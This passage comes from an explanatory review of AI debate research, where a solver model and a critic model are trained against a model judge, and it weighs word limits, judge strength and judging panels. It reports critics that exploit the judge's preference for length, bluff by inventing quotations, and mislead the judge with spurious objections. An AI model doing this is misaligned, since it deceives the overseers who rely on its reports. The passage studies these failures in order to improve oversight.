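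The incentives also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. Alice followed it at first, then learned to ignore it and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had learned bad aims in training might be harder to correct than one that was merely told to misbehave.

### What word limits fixed and what they cost

In the early runs without word limits, Bob won on almost every problem because his critiques grew much longer and the judge favoured long answers. Alice and Bob were the same model, but Bob's role gave him an easier way to exploit the judge.

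Such an imbalance can ruin training even if correct solutions still do slightly better than wrong ones. Suppose that in a balanced game the judge votes for 75% of Alice's correct solutions and 25% of her wrong ones, so being right raises her expected reward by 50 percentage points. If Bob gains an 800-point Elo lead, the judge votes for about 3% of her correct solutions and 0.3% of her wrong ones, and being right adds less than three points. Even if the judge voted eight times independently on each solution, about four in five correct ones would receive no votes in their favor, so Alice would seldom learn that they were correct.

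To make the contest more even, Kenton and colleagues limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced his reward if he wrote more. Alice's solutions had no limit, but her rebuttals did in the versions that allowed them. All three limits kept Bob from dominating throughout, and peak accuracy was similar across them. At 150 words he became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

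When two parties are equally matched, a court can cap their spending to save money without changing either one's chances. Here a cap on words also protected the judge's accuracy. But a critic with 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle error clearly enough for a weaker judge to follow. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a real drawback and would prefer to balance the game in a way that lets the critic say more.

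Khan and colleagues had run into the same problem. When they asked debaters for 200 or 300 words instead of 100, the debaters' ratings rose, and their model judges sometimes preferred longer arguments that were worse. They therefore rejected drafts shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Human judges may need longer arguments than this. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge, and most of the others saw no difference.

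### When the judge is the bottleneck

A weaker judge gives the critic a larger edge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob then relied mainly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal kept the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge, although the extra round had made no difference with that judge. A rebuttal may therefore help most when the judge cannot check the critic's claims.

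Making the critic more capable may not be enough to make the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues separately trained Bob with the true answers while Alice stayed fixed. He learned to classify her solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too inconsistent for him to learn from. Either way, knowing the truth did not readily make him persuasive, and stronger debaters can make the judge more accurate only if it does.

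Kenton and colleagues compare their results with two other projects from 2026. In one, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics in a similar way, and the debaters' solutions also became more accurate. But the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable, whereas the judge in Kenton and colleagues' project stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues see a key difference in that Wells and colleagues' model had almost mastered its problems before training began. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by restricting its private reasoning. The Kenton and Wells projects also used different models and problems, so the comparison does not show why the judge became less reliable in only one of them.

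Gould and colleagues did not train their debaters but approximated training by generating several responses and selecting the best. Adding a critic made the answers more accurate, but selecting stronger critiques added little. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Together, these experiments give better evidence for having a critic than for making it as persuasive as possible.

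### Measuring the balance

A developer cannot make this kind of debate fair by adjusting the rules until each role wins half the time. If 75% of Alice's solutions are correct, a perfect judge would let Bob win only 25% of debates. For Bob to win half, the judge would have to reject at least a third of the correct solutions. Win rates are a better guide when the two sides defend assigned answers and can swap them, as in Khan and colleagues' tournament. When the roles differ, the developer needs some problems with known answers so she can check separately how often the judge accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones.

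The balance can also change during training. A steady win rate may mean neither side is learning or both are improving at the same pace. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues matched each role against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for the first 40%, after which neither made consistent progress. In preliminary runs with a critic that did not train, the results were no better than with no critic. Alice may have improved beyond the critic's level, in which case equality at the start would not have lasted.

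### Whether a panel of judges would help

A panel of judges corrects mistakes that its members make independently, but it can magnify an edge that sways them all. Suppose five judges vote independently, each with the chances of choosing the right answer estimated earlier for the GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters. With two equal copies of GPT-4-Turbo, the majority is right about 90% of the time, up from 76% for one judge. When GPT-4-Turbo faces GPT-3.5-Turbo, the majority is right only 59% of the time, down from 64%. The panel almost always reaches the right verdict when the stronger debater is right, but when the weaker debater is right, its chance of winning falls from 32% to 18%. Adding judges in this way makes it more important that the debaters be equally capable.

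Real panels gain less than this from equally capable debaters, because their members make some of the same mistakes. When Khan and colleagues took a majority of three votes from GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy after debates rose by about four percentage points, less than half the gain independent judges would have made. Further votes did not help. After consultancies, voting lowered accuracy slightly.

Judges who respond to different things should be harder to sway all at once. Khan and colleagues' three model judges ranked some of the debaters differently, so a mixed panel might weaken an edge that works mainly on one judge. Discussion might help too, as it did on the mixed panels in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study. If each person has a 30% chance of identifying the altered side in a debate like Liu and colleagues', at least one member of a five-person panel will do so 83% of the time, but a majority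 will do so only 16% of the time. In a simple vote, one observant member would usually be outvoted. Liu and colleagues' participants judged alone, so their experiment does not show whether that member could persuade the others.
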